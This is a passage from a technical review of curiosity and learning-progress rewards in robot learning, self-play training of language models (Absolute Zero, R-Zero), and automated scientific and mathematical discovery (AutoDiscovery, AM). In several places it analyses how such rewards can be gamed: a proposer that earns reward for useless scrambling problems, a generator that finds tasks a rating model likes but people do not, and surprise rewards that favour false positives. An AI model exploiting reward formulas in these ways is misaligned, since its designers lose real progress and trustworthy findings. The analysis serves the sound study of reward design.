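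They tried this on a simulated arm with 15 joints that could reach less than a ninth of the space from which it drew its goals. For a while, the algorithm chose goals the arm could never reach because the formula used an absolute value. Some large regions included a small reachable area where the arm had already succeeded, so their average competence started high. As the arm tried other points there and failed, the average fell, and the fall raised the regions' interest scores. This stopped once the algorithm had split these regions further and competence in the unreachable parts had settled at a low level.

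The method eventually beat random movement when the goal space was 100 times larger than the reachable area, but random movement did better when it was 400 times larger. Baranes and Oudeyer concluded that a person still has to set rough limits on the goals.

In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021), Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used learning progress to choose training tasks in Minecraft. Their agent had five minutes to obtain a requested item, chosen from 107 that ranged from dirt to diamond tools. Many items require obtaining others first. The researchers measured progress on each item as the difference between a fast-moving and a slow-moving average of the agent's success rate. The agent then spent about 90% of its practice on the fifth of items with the most progress.

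| Training method | Items obtained at least 5% of the time |
|---|---|
| Items requested at random | 17 |
| With a bonus for collecting any item | 43 |
| With a bonus only for items not yet learned | About 70 |
| With that bonus and ALP choosing the requests | 82 |

The bonuses therefore produced most of the improvement, and ALP added about 12 items. Each row comes from a single run because one run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors. The researchers say results varied little between runs.

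A version that counted only increases in success reached 79 items, but it repeatedly forgot and rediscovered many of them. For example, when the agent got better at collecting saplings, it spent more time above ground, which improved its success with other surface items and led to still more practice there, while it forgot how to mine. With the absolute value of the change in success, the drop in mining skill triggered more mining practice before the agent had lost the skill.

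Kanitscheider and colleagues gave extra weight to changes at low success rates, since an agent that goes from almost never succeeding to succeeding 5% of the time has acquired a new skill. *Self-Paced Absolute Learning Progress as a Regularized Approach to Curriculum Learning* (2023) instead gives more weight to changes at high scores, because an agent can move from one poor score to another without improving its policy. The right choice probably depends on whether an agent can score by accident. An agent seldom obtains a diamond in Minecraft that way, but it can easily score by accident in a task that gives partial credit.

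### Endless variations

Rewarding learning progress rules out tasks that are impossible or already mastered, but it still rewards pointless tasks that the agent can learn. For example, an agent that can collect one piece of wood can soon learn to collect two, then three. Suppose each new variant starts at 80% success because of what the agent learned from the previous one, and rises to 100%. Five variants then give as much reward as one skill learned from nothing, and there is always another variant, just as there is always another wall of digits to memorise.

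*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) adds a language model's judgement to the schedule. The researchers argue that no simple formula captures what people find worthwhile or boring, but language models are trained on a great deal of text about it. The model is given a list of tasks that the agent already does well and is prompted to pick which others would be interesting to learn next. OMNI multiplies the practice weight of tasks it labels boring by 0.001, while learning progress alone sets the weights of the rest.

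The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The researchers treated 15 of the game's own tasks as interesting, then added 90 boring variants, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. The table gives medians over ten runs. A task counts as learned if the agent succeeds at least 20% of the time.

| How tasks were chosen | Learned, of 105 possible | Interesting ones learned, of 15 | Average success on interesting tasks |
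|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| OMNI | 82 | 14 | 78% |

Although OMNI's agent rarely practised the boring variants, it even learned more of them, presumably because skill at the basic tasks carried over. In BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, the agent learned eight tasks with OMNI, four with learning progress and one with random task selection.

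The Crafter test made GPT-3's judgement fairly easy. The researchers had decided which tasks were boring, the variants followed an obvious pattern, and the prompt included examples of the choice they wanted. GPT-3 did almost as well as an oracle with access to the right answers, so it could recover the researchers' distinction. The test doesn't show whether it could rank tasks whose value people dispute.

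In a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 also invented the tasks and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. The agent learned 13 of these tasks, compared with two when learning progress was used to select from randomly assembled tasks. Random assembly produces tasks such as breaking an egg, then putting a potato in the sink and slicing the bread, so much of the difference may come from GPT-4 proposing easier tasks. A successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), compares each new task with the most similar ones in an archive and uses a model to judge whether it is different enough to keep.

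Herrmann and Schmidhuber object that what a person would want to learn next may not be what a machine can learn most from, because people and machines know different things and learn in different ways. A language model also has no special knowledge of what it could learn to compress better, and its judgement is least reliable in fields that people have not yet explored. OMNI answers part of this objection because learning progress still measures what the agent can learn. But a task that the language model wrongly calls boring gets a thousandth of its normal weight, so the agent will rarely try it and the mistake is very unlikely to be corrected.

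Zhang and colleagues expect another problem if a task generator is trained to maximise the language model's interest ratings, because it would probably find tasks that the model rates as interesting but people do not. They suggest updating the model regularly with human ratings.

### Predicting progress on untried goals

Measuring ALP requires repeated attempts at each goal, which is impractical with tens of thousands of goals. Regularly testing the agent on every goal would take longer than training it. Designers can group similar goals and measure progress for each group, but they must know in advance which goals are similar.

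Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, had a language-model agent learn this for itself. The method works as follows:

1. A copy of the agent's language model reads a goal and predicts the probability that the agent will achieve it.
2. The copy trains on the results of recent attempts. Because it represents similar goals in similar ways, a success at growing one plant also raises its prediction for others.
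3. The method stores older versions of the copy. The ALP of any goal, practised or not, is the absolute difference between the current prediction and an older one.
4. A bandit picks goals in proportion to their ALP, with some random choices.

They tested it in Little-Zoo, a text game in which the agent picks up objects and combines them to grow plants and animals. Of 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible, such as growing a lion when the scene had no water for the plants its prey would eat. Only about 25 goals involved growing a carnivore, the hardest kind.

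After 500,000 attempts, MAGELLAN was the only method without hand-made groups of goals to reach 90% success on every kind of goal. A method that used the designers' groups learned faster. All the impossible goals were in one of its groups, so it could rule them out together, while MAGELLAN's random choices still included them.

MAGELLAN's predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average for goals the agent had never practised, compared with 0.09 for the hand-made groups. The error was largest for carnivores, at 0.30. Tracking each goal separately gave an error of 0.53, but that method had no information about new goals and so predicted failure.

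MAGELLAN uses past progress to predict progress on similar goals, but it does not forecast breakthroughs on unfamiliar ones. When the researchers replaced all the goals while the agent was still improving at growing carnivores, MAGELLAN transferred that progress to the new carnivore goals and did better than a method that tracked each goal separately. It had no such advantage when they replaced the goals after progress had stopped everywhere. Little-Zoo is also deterministic, so the experiment gives little evidence about how MAGELLAN would perform when outcomes depend on luck.

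### Tasks made by an adversary

A second program could generate the tasks and receive a reward of 1 whenever the learner fails, in the hope that it will keep finding the learner's weaknesses. If the learner succeeds with probability p, the generator's average reward is 1 − p, which is highest when p = 0. The generator can keep earning the maximum by creating impossible tasks, such as mazes with no exit.

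One remedy is to reward regret, the gap between the best possible result and the learner's own. In a maze with no exit, even the best player scores zero, so there is no regret. Because the best possible result is usually unknown, Kanitscheider and colleagues describe methods that substitute the best result seen so far. Luck can then affect the reward again. If a task is a coin toss, the best result is 1 and the average is 0.5, so the estimated regret stays at 0.5 although no player could average more.

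Another remedy is to reward learnability, defined as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's probability of succeeding at a task. This is half the probability that two attempts at the same task have different results.

| Success rate p | Failure, 1 − p | Estimated regret | Learnability, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

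At p = 0 the learner never sees a success to imitate, and at p = 1 it has no failure to correct. At p = 0.5 it gets plenty of both. *Actor-Curator* (2026) derives a similar rule for language models that train on groups of attempts at the same problem. Training scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average p and dividing by its standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)). A success then scores (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) and a failure −p/√(p(1 − p)). The average size of these scores is

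p · (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) + (1 − p) · p/√(p(1 − p)) = 2√(p(1 − p))

which also peaks at p = 0.5. The scores determine how strongly the problem pushes on the model's weights. As with television static, though, a strong push need not teach anything.

Learnability therefore has its own noisy-TV problem. A task decided by a coin toss gets the highest possible score, however long the agent trains. Kanitscheider and colleagues give a more realistic case, in which a Minecraft agent has to collect jungle wood but starts in a jungle only 20% of the time. Even a perfect agent would succeed in only 20% of attempts, so the task's learnability would stay at 0.16 although learning progress would be zero.

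### Language models that write their own problems

Since 2025, researchers have used rewards of this kind to train language models on problems that the models write themselves. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a single model alternates between proposing coding problems and solving them. Each problem consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three hidden. To solve it, the model has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples.

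Python runs each proposed program to obtain the correct answer. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky software packages, or give different outputs on two runs. The solver then attempts each problem several times, and the proposer's reward is

0 if the solver always fails or always succeeds, and 1 − p otherwise

where p is the share of attempts that succeed. For problems marked right or wrong, this is exactly the estimated regret in the table above. Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula pays most for problems that the solver almost never gets right. The limited number of attempts softens this, because a very hard problem will often produce no successes and earn nothing. With eight attempts, the expected reward is highest for problems with a true success rate of about 26%. With 64 attempts, that falls to about 6%.

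Training that started from one trivial program, which returns its input, raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding benchmarks and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics benchmarks. Its combined average of 50.4 was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems chosen by people, though several models trained on human mathematics problems did better at mathematics. The gain grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. The proposer had no control over these benchmarks, so the scores are good evidence that the model learned reusable skills from the proposer's problems.

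Zhao and colleagues present the aim of the proposer's reward as maximising the model's learning progress, but the formula uses only the model's current success rate. Measuring progress would mean training on a problem and testing the model again, which takes far more computation. As a result, a useless problem can earn a high reward. For example, a short program could scramble a number thoroughly and return only the last bit. It always gives the same output, so it passes the check for randomness, but a solver that can't follow the scrambling will guess right half the time. The proposer then receives 0.5 under this formula, and would receive the maximum under p(1 − p).

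### Hard, wrong and ambiguous problems

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, checked whether the problems in Absolute Zero become trivial over time. They took 800 problems from different stages of training and had both the trained and original models attempt each one eight times. Later problems were harder, which is what the reward is meant to encourage. A harder problem isn't necessarily new or useful, since a proposer can make a program harder to follow by adding arbitrary steps.

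The researchers also replaced the reward with one that peaks at a 50% success rate. Final accuracy was 2% lower, which suggests that the exact target matters less than other parts of the system. The model's outputs became less varied during training, but more slowly when they stopped training the proposer.

Chae and colleagues also measured the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a benchmark problem. The trained model did better when k was small, but the original model caught up when k was large. Training had therefore mostly made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. The study covered only two small models, and the effect may differ in larger ones.

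Wrong and ambiguous problems are a greater risk where no program can check the answers. R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, has a challenger that writes questions and a solver that votes on the answers. As *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) sets out, the challenger's reward is

1 − 2 |v − ½|

where v is the share of the solver's answers that match the most common one. This measures agreement, not correctness. If a question has two reasonable readings and the solver's answers split evenly between them, the challenger earns the maximum of 1. If six answers in ten share the same mistake, it earns 0.8, and a solver that trained on the voted answer would learn the mistake. The reward also favours questions on which half the answers disagree with the vote, so the vote is less trustworthy there than on easy questions. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via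 Margin Reward* criticises the formula for measuring only how confused the solver is, and not whether solving the problem would improve its skills.

Many successors bring in information from outside this loop. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the challenger a few human-written examples and trains the solver on medium-difficulty problems, both human-written and generated by the challenger. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains search agents on questions whose answers the system can verify. In *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, one model proposes a picture and a question, and another writes code that draws the picture. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver. A judge can reject nonsensical questions, but if it is a language model that shares the solver's misconceptions, it may accept the solver's wrong answers.

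## Curiosity rewards in automated scientific discovery

Scientific hypotheses can be contradicted by data, which gives them an advantage over problems whose answers no program can check. Choosing which hypotheses to test is harder, and several systems now use curiosity rewards to do it.

### Searching for variety

The first such systems adapted the goal-setting method that Baranes and Oudeyer had used for robot arms. Reinke, Etcheverry and Oudeyer (2020), in *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Diverse Patterns in Self-Organizing Systems*, applied it to a cellular automaton with continuous values, in which blobs can form, move and hold their shape. The program picks a target in a space of pattern features, alters the earlier settings that came closest to it and runs the simulation again. A neural network learns the features from the patterns found so far. The program found a wider variety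 of patterns than simpler searches, and did as well as a version pretrained on patterns collected by experts.

Grizou, Points and colleagues (2020) gave a chemistry robot a similar algorithm in *A curious formulation robot enables the discovery of a novel protocell behavior*. The robot mixed oils, placed droplets in water and filmed them. With the same number of experiments, the algorithm produced about ten times as much variety in droplet behaviour as a random search. From the results, the researchers noticed that some droplets responded suddenly to small changes in temperature.

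Both systems were rewarded for finding variety, not for learning, and only in features that the designers, or a network they had set up, could measure. A robot that tracks how droplets move would not be rewarded for finding a change in their chemistry, so people still had to recognise which of the new behaviours mattered.

### How AutoDiscovery measures surprise

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, replaced variety with a reward for changing a language model's mind. Their system receives a dataset and a description of its columns, but no research question. It works as follows:

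1. A language model proposes an analysis and a hypothesis about the result, such as "donors with more education score higher on a memory test".
2. The system asks a language model n times whether the hypothesis is true, without showing it the result. With GPT-4o, n is 30. Because the answers are sampled with some randomness, they can differ.
3. Other copies of the model write Python code for the analysis, run it, fix errors in up to six attempts, and check that the code followed the plan.
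4. The system asks the same question n more times, this time showing the result.
5. It calculates how far the answers have shifted.

The calculation treats the model's belief as a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each probability between 0 and 1 is. If k₁ answers were "true" before the result and k₂ after it, then

belief before = Beta(1 + k₁, 1 + n − k₁)

belief after = Beta(1 + k₁ + k₂, 1 + 2n − k₁ − k₂)

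Bayesian surprise is the KL divergence between the belief distributions before and after the analysis, which is the information gain about how likely the hypothesis is to be supported. A result counts as a surprise only if the average belief also crosses 50%. Suppose 24 of 30 answers are "true" before the analysis and none are after it. The average belief falls from 25/32 (78%) to 25/62 (40%), so the result counts as a surprise, with a KL divergence of about 14 bits.

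The second formula includes the earlier answers, so the new ones have to outweigh them. A model that starts with 24 "true" answers must give at most 6 after the analysis for the result to count as a surprise. If it gives 10, it mostly rejects the hypothesis, but its average belief is still 56%, so the system records no surprise.

The rule has the opposite fault when the model is undecided. If the model answers "true" half the time both before and after an inconclusive analysis, chance differences between the two sets of 30 answers would produce a recorded surprise about 35% of the time. This is a small noisy-TV problem within the reward. It almost disappears if the model answers "true" 80% of the time both before and after, and a later version of the system avoids most of it by requiring the average answer to move by at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

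### Choosing the next hypothesis

AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree. Each new one grows out of an earlier one, and the model that proposes it sees the experiments on the path back to the root. To decide where to add the next hypothesis, the system scores each branch H:

score = surprises in the branch / visits to the branch + C · √(2 ln(visits to the parent) / visits to the branch)

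The first term favours branches that have produced surprises, and the second favours branches the system has rarely tried. The constant C sets the balance between them. With C = 1 and 100 visits to the parent, a branch with 6 surprises in 20 visits scores 0.30 + 0.68 = 0.98, while one with 1 surprise in 5 visits scores 0.20 + 1.36 = 1.56, so the system tries the second. Another rule, progressive widening, limits how many children a hypothesis can have until the search has visited it more often.

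In this formula, every surprise counts as 1, whatever its size. A shift from near certainty to near certainty of the opposite helps a branch no more than a slight shift across 50%.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with 500 hypotheses per run. Tree search found 5–29% more surprises than the other ways of choosing hypotheses, and did best on 17 of the datasets. All the methods used the same reward, so this comparison is evidence about the search, not about whether surprise is worth looking for. The advantage disappeared with o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length, where following the most surprising branch worked as well as tree search.

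### Whether people were surprised too

The researchers compared the surprise reward with three others by running the same search with each. For the other three, they asked the language model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. Three people with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical field then rated each hypothesis. The paper gives the number of hypotheses as "500+" in one place and as 1,620, pooled across the four rewards, in another.

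| Reward used in the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 67% | 73% | 79% |
| Model asked if surprising | 11% | 76% | 80% |
| Model asked if interesting | 15% | 74% | 78% |
| Model asked if useful | 21% | 73% | 78% |

(The last two columns are average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, shown as percentages.)

The large gap in the first column suggests that measuring a change in belief works far better than asking a model whether it is surprised. The other columns show no such gap. People found the surprising hypotheses no more interesting or useful than the rest.

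"Experts" is too strong a word for the raters. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, an online platform for study participants, and the typical rater spent about a minute on each hypothesis. Raters who knew the dataset and its field well were surprised by 62% of the findings, compared with 64% for those who did not.

In the survey, the researchers asked people whether they believed a hypothesis, found it interesting or thought the answer would be useful. None of the questions came after the result, so the researchers presumably counted a person as surprised when their belief disagreed with the system's finding. If so, the 67% includes cases where the person was right and the analysis was wrong.

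### What a change of belief can mean

A large shift in the model's answers can have at least four causes, and all four earn the same reward.

| Cause | Example | A check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A real discovery | A tumour type provokes more immune activity than doctors thought | It holds in new patients |
| An error in the analysis | The code drops half the rows by accident | Someone else repeats the analysis |
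| A quirk of the dataset | The worst storms happened to fall in years with only female names | It disappears in other data or after adjusting for the year |
| A gap in the model's knowledge | The result is in a textbook the model never learned from | A search of the literature |

Two of the researchers checked for the second cause by reviewing 175 analyses of one dataset, and judged about 98% to be valid experiments that the code had carried out faithfully. But code that follows its plan exactly can still produce a false result. If a dataset contained no real effects, 500 tests at the usual 5% threshold would give about 25 false positives, and a reward for surprise would favour the least plausible of them.

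Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that surprising a language model is only a stand-in for novelty to people. They suggest giving the model published papers before measuring its belief, which would address the fourth cause but not the second or third.

A system can also produce surprises easily, and indefinitely, by inventing plausible relationships that turn out not to exist. In most of the fields studied, more surprises came from hypotheses that the model first rated as probably true and then as probably false than from the reverse. Some of these refutations are important, as when a trusted treatment doesn't work, but others only refute something that nobody had proposed before the system did.

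### Surprised by the same finding again

A system can also earn a reward for repeating a discovery in different words. AutoDiscovery measures the model's initial belief in each hypothesis separately, without giving it the results of earlier analyses. If the system finds that income predicts savings among men, the finding that income predicts savings among older men can still count as surprising. This resembles rewarding an agent for relearning something it has forgotten, except that this model never learned the earlier finding.

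The developers measured the problem a year later in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026). They showed the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its initial belief. The average number of surprises in 200 hypotheses fell from 85 to 53, a net drop of 37%. About 54% of the original surprises disappeared, but new ones equal to 16% of the original number appeared because the earlier findings sometimes moved the model's initial belief in the wrong direction.

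Specialists in neuroscience and social science also looked at the system's surprises alongside its related earlier findings. They judged that the earlier findings already revealed much of the answer for 13 of 44 surprises in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

Rewarding only the surprises that remain after this reminder did not help on its own, and the search found nearly the same number of them as before. The reward determined which branch to extend, but the system still picked at random from the hypotheses it had already prepared there. Agarwal and colleagues therefore changed how the system picks hypotheses. The new system discards near-duplicates before testing them, skips hypotheses on which earlier findings have already shifted the model's belief, and picks the remaining candidate least similar to past ones.

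Together these changes produced about 41 more lasting surprises per 500 experiments, a gain of 31%. Removing duplicates accounted for roughly half of the gain. Because the gain was measured with the same model-based score that the new search was built to raise, it shows that the search repeated itself less but doesn't show that more of the findings are true.

### Tests with known answers

*Searching for What Matters* (2026) tests systems on artificial datasets because real ones rarely come with a list of everything true about them. It takes the column names and typical values of 15 real datasets, from fields such as health and finance, and generates new data containing 351 planted causes of some outcome. The system sees only the data, not the simulation that generated it. The evaluator tests each cause the system proposes by changing it in the simulation and measuring what happens to the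 outcome.

| System | Claims that were correct | Planted causes found |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that cannot run code | 18% | 33% |
| AutoDiscovery | 21% | 38% |
| Claude Code, a general programming agent | 31% | 39% |
| HypAgent, the study's own system | 47% | 51% |

AutoDiscovery did only slightly better than a model that could not run any analysis. *Searching for What Matters* suggests this is probably because a reward for surprise can favour an unexpected correlation over a real but unsurprising cause. The data included decoy columns, which rise and fall with the outcome without affecting it, and a reward for surprise does not penalise them. However, the test was strict in requiring each claim to give the size of the effect to within 10%, and AutoDiscovery was not designed to produce causal claims of this kind.

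After each accepted finding, HypAgent fits a simple model to the outcome, subtracts what the finding explains, and searches for causes of what is left. A restatement of an old finding has no value because it explains none of the remainder. This method is closer to rewarding a fall in prediction error than to rewarding surprise. Without the subtraction, the system produced 69% more duplicates, and the share of correct claims fell by 15 percentage points.

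A second comparison, *StatefulDiscovery* (Chen, Liu and Yang, 2026), used 40 tasks with real data. A language model scored each claim on how well the evidence supported it and how much it added to a basic first analysis. Only 9.3% of AutoDiscovery's claims scored well on both, compared with 12.3% for a plain programming agent and 24.5% for the researchers' own system, which keeps a record of competing explanations and open doubts. Two annotators with doctoral-level training scored a sample of the claims, and their scores were mostly within one point of the model's on a five-point scale. Each system could run only 40 pieces of code, which may be too few for AutoDiscovery's tree search, designed for 500 hypotheses.

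One task concerned whether hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Among the findings shown, AutoDiscovery received its highest reward for rejecting a U-shaped relation between a name's femininity and the storm's property damage. Average belief in that relation fell from 73% to 26%. Chen and colleagues' system instead traced the link between names and deaths to the 1960s, when all the storms had female names and a few were catastrophic. AutoDiscovery treated each hypothesis as a separate item, so it earned no extra reward for connecting them into an explanation.

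Each study introduced a competing system and designed the test that system won, so their results call for some caution. Still, both found that a general programming agent with no curiosity reward did better than AutoDiscovery.

### Rewarding claims for being true

Surprise could also be combined with a check on truth. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, asked language models for claims about two large tables of machine-learning results, so that every claim could be checked exactly. Their score for a set of claims is

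score = number of true claims − number that a panel of other models expected to be true

If the panel expects six of ten claims to hold and eight do, the score is 2. A false claim lowers the score even if it is surprising, and an obvious true claim adds almost nothing.

The best method prompted Claude Sonnet for 30 claims, then prompted it separately to keep the 10 it believed but expected other models to doubt. On one of the tables, this raised the score by 1.8 per run, while the share of true claims rose from 79% to 83%. The size of the gain is uncertain because the same few claims recurred across runs. It is also unclear how the selection works, because Sonnet's separately measured beliefs did not match the instruction.

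In the same study, one version of the system was tuned to raise another model's ratings for novelty and quality, which replaced the check. The ratings went up, but the share of true claims fell by 46–68%. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Evans, 2026), scientists rated hypotheses that language models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own papers. Widely used measures of novelty agreed only weakly with the scientists' judgements. These results matter for systems such as OMNI, which rely on a language model to judge what is interesting.

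### A finding that reached the laboratory

A tool that suggests hypotheses can be useful even if most of them lead nowhere. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released AutoDiscovery to the public in February 2026. Cancer researchers in Seattle ran it on The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large and much-studied collection of tumour data. Ai2 (2026) reports that AutoDiscovery found signs of immune activity in invasive lobular carcinoma, which makes up about 15% of breast cancers diagnosed in the United States. Doctors had thought this cancer unlikely to respond to drugs that work through the immune system.

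The researchers found the same pattern in a second group of patients and then in laboratory tests on tumour samples. Those steps rule out an analysis error or a quirk of one dataset, which the reward could not do. Clinical trials would still be needed to show that patients benefit from the drugs.

The account comes from the developer and describes one success, but omits how many other surprises the team examined and dropped. Bodhisattwa Majumder, who helped create the system, says in The AI Economy's *Ai2’s AutoDiscovery Uses AI to Find Hidden Hypotheses in Big Data* that a surprising result is worth looking at, and that perhaps "one or two" might deserve a paper.

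### Five conditions for curiosity

Majumder's system chooses experiments by what they might teach a model. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, (2026) argue that most language-model agents do not. A language model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so a given text always produces the same probabilities for the next word. Drawing several answers, searching a tree of possible answers or adding retrieved documents changes the input or how the system samples from those probabilities, but it doesn't change what the model has learned. The researchers call these methods stochastic exploration.

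They propose calling a system "curious" only if it meets the first four of these conditions. The fifth applies only when nobody has told the agent what to study.

| Condition | What it requires | Suggested test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | Predictions of how the world responds to the agent's actions | Record predictions before acting and compare them with what happens |
| Update from interaction | Predictions that improve during a task because of what the agent observes | Error on held-out cases falls more than for an agent that did not see the observations |
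| Act to learn | Actions chosen partly for the improvement they should bring | Between equally useful actions, the agent takes the more informative one, and stops doing so without the intrinsic reward |
| Retain the improvement | Knowledge that outlasts the text the model can read at once | Accuracy survives clearing that text, but not clearing the agent's stored records too |
| Choose what to investigate | Questions that come from the agent | None given |

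The tests are useful even to someone who rejects the definition, and the second closely resembles a sealed audit with a control group. No current benchmark includes them. Existing evaluations of research agents mostly score the final product, which doesn't show whether the agent learned anything along the way.

*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) draws a different definition of curiosity from psychology. It includes a property missing from the newer list, that curiosity about a question should stop once the agent has the answer.

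### Which systems meet them

Amayuelas and colleagues apply their conditions to several groups of systems:

- Reflexion, which stores written reflections on past failures, and Voyager, a Minecraft agent that builds a library of skills, both keep what they gain. Neither makes predictions that it scores against the world, so neither can choose actions to improve them.
- The AI Scientist, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve make real progress on problems that people have set. They choose their own intermediate steps but not the goal or the measure of success, so they fail the fifth condition.
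- WorldLLM keeps a list of written hypotheses about a simulated world, revises them after each observation, and explores where they predict badly. It meets the first four conditions without changing any weights. A version that rewarded learning progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate, the same difficulty that smaller agents had with noisy data.
- SENSEI trains a world model and seeks out situations where that model is uncertain. A fixed standard of what is interesting also guides it.
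- AutoDiscovery comes closest to choosing its own questions, though people still supply the data.

The verdict on AutoDiscovery seems generous. Under the proposed tests, the original version would probably fail the second condition, because it measures the model's belief in each new hypothesis without giving it the earlier results. The later version retrieves those results from storage, so it is more likely to meet the second and fourth conditions.

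### Rewards for unusual answers

A separate group of methods fails the first condition because their bonus depends on the model's own text. The main example is Curiosity-Driven Exploration (CDE), which Dai, Song and colleagues introduced in 2025 for training models on problems with checkable answers. Such training tends to make a model repeat one style of solution. CDE counters this with a bonus based on perplexity, which measures how improbable the model found the words it wrote:

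perplexity = 2^(average log-loss per token)

If the model gives each token it chooses a probability of 1/4, the average log-loss is 2 bits and the perplexity is 4. A routine solution has a perplexity close to 1. The model therefore gets extra reward for solutions it would rarely write. CDE raised scores on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination by about 3 points compared with the same training without the bonus.

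Amayuelas and colleagues accept that varied answers make training more robust and help it escape dead ends, but they object to calling this curiosity. A model can write improbable text without finding out anything about the world, and its random choices can produce such text endlessly. If perplexity were the only reward, the model could earn it by writing gibberish. CDE prevents this by also rewarding correct answers.

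Their objection applies more to the perplexity bonus than to CDE as a whole. CDE's second bonus rewards disagreement between several trained estimates of the reward a solution will earn. Those estimates predict the answer checker's result, which comes from outside the model. Earlier agents used much the same kind of ensemble to estimate information gain.

### Learning within the context window

The objection to Amayuelas and colleagues that is hardest to answer is that a language model can learn without changing its weights. Its context window is the text it can use at once. If an agent runs ten experiments and the results are in that window, its predictions about the eleventh can improve. Researchers call this in-context learning, and one account treats it as Bayesian inference about which of many familiar situations the model is in.

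In reply, Amayuelas and colleagues concede that in-context learning can satisfy the first two conditions, with some limits, but they argue that it fails the other two on its own. In their view, better predictions don't make an agent choose experiments for the information they would provide, and anything the model learns in context is lost when the text drops out of the context window. They add that changing the prompt or sampling method can't fix either failure.

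That last claim is doubtful. Their own example of a curious agent keeps several hypotheses about a new material, predicts the result of each possible experiment and runs the one that would best separate them. A language model can follow those steps if told to, and can write its conclusions to a file for later. WorldLLM does something similar, and it passes. Fixed weights are also weaker evidence against learning than they seem, since an ideal Bayesian observer applies one unchanging rule to a growing body of data and still learns.

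The evidence on whether today's agents behave this way is mixed. Yang and Shi gave GPT the results of 100 small experiments before it proposed claims. GPT scored higher with the real results than when they shuffled or withheld the numbers, so it was using the observations. But asking for 40 claims instead of 10 used fewer resources and worked equally well on one of the two tables. An apparent gain for Claude models was an artefact of an early scoring method.

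Amayuelas and colleagues cite two other relevant studies. One of them, *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026), found that agents come across useful information in their surroundings and then fail to act on it. Giving an agent tools therefore doesn't guarantee that it will change its behaviour in response to what it observes.

In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to choose observations for a second model with fixed weights, and rewarded the policy for how much the second model's predictions improved. This worked only when the policy's actions didn't change the environment. Analysing a fixed dataset meets that requirement, but running a chemistry experiment or editing a program does not, because each action changes what the agent will find next.

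## Choosing which mathematics to develop

Mathematics mostly avoids the coding errors and dataset quirks that can produce false surprises in science, because proof checkers such as Lean can confirm each result. Experiments are also cheap, fast and digital, as Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics*. But most true statements are worthless, so an agent can waste its time even if every theorem it proves is true. That makes mathematics a good place to test whether compression or learning progress picks out the mathematics that people value.

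A machine can produce true statements forever by working out 2 + 3 = 5, 2 + 4 = 6 and so on. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026), rewarding an agent for every new state works for learning a maze but fails in mathematics, where only some new states are interesting. The problem grows as proofs become easier to produce. Gangloff reports in *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) that Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in eleven days, largely on its own. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups, which it calls the longest proof in the history of mathematics.

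### Hand-written rules

The first well-known attempt to automate the choice was the program *AM* (Lenat, 1976). AM started with 115 simple concepts about sets and about 250 rules of thumb. One rule was to study the inputs that give a function's extreme outputs, whenever those outputs can be ordered. Applied to the divisors of a number, this rule leads to numbers with very few divisors, which are the primes, and to numbers with unusually many, and AM found both. It also conjectured that every number factors into primes in only one way, though it couldn't prove anything.

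AM kept a list of up to 4,000 possible tasks and always did the one with the highest interest score. Colton, Bundy and Walsh describe the scoring rules in *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*. For example, a concept is dull if several searches turn up few examples, and interesting if all its examples share a rare property. But 33 of the 43 rules for scoring concepts based a concept's interest on that of something else, such as a related concept. A user could also mark a concept as interesting by naming it, and the theory would then grow around that concept, so some of AM's apparent taste came from the user.

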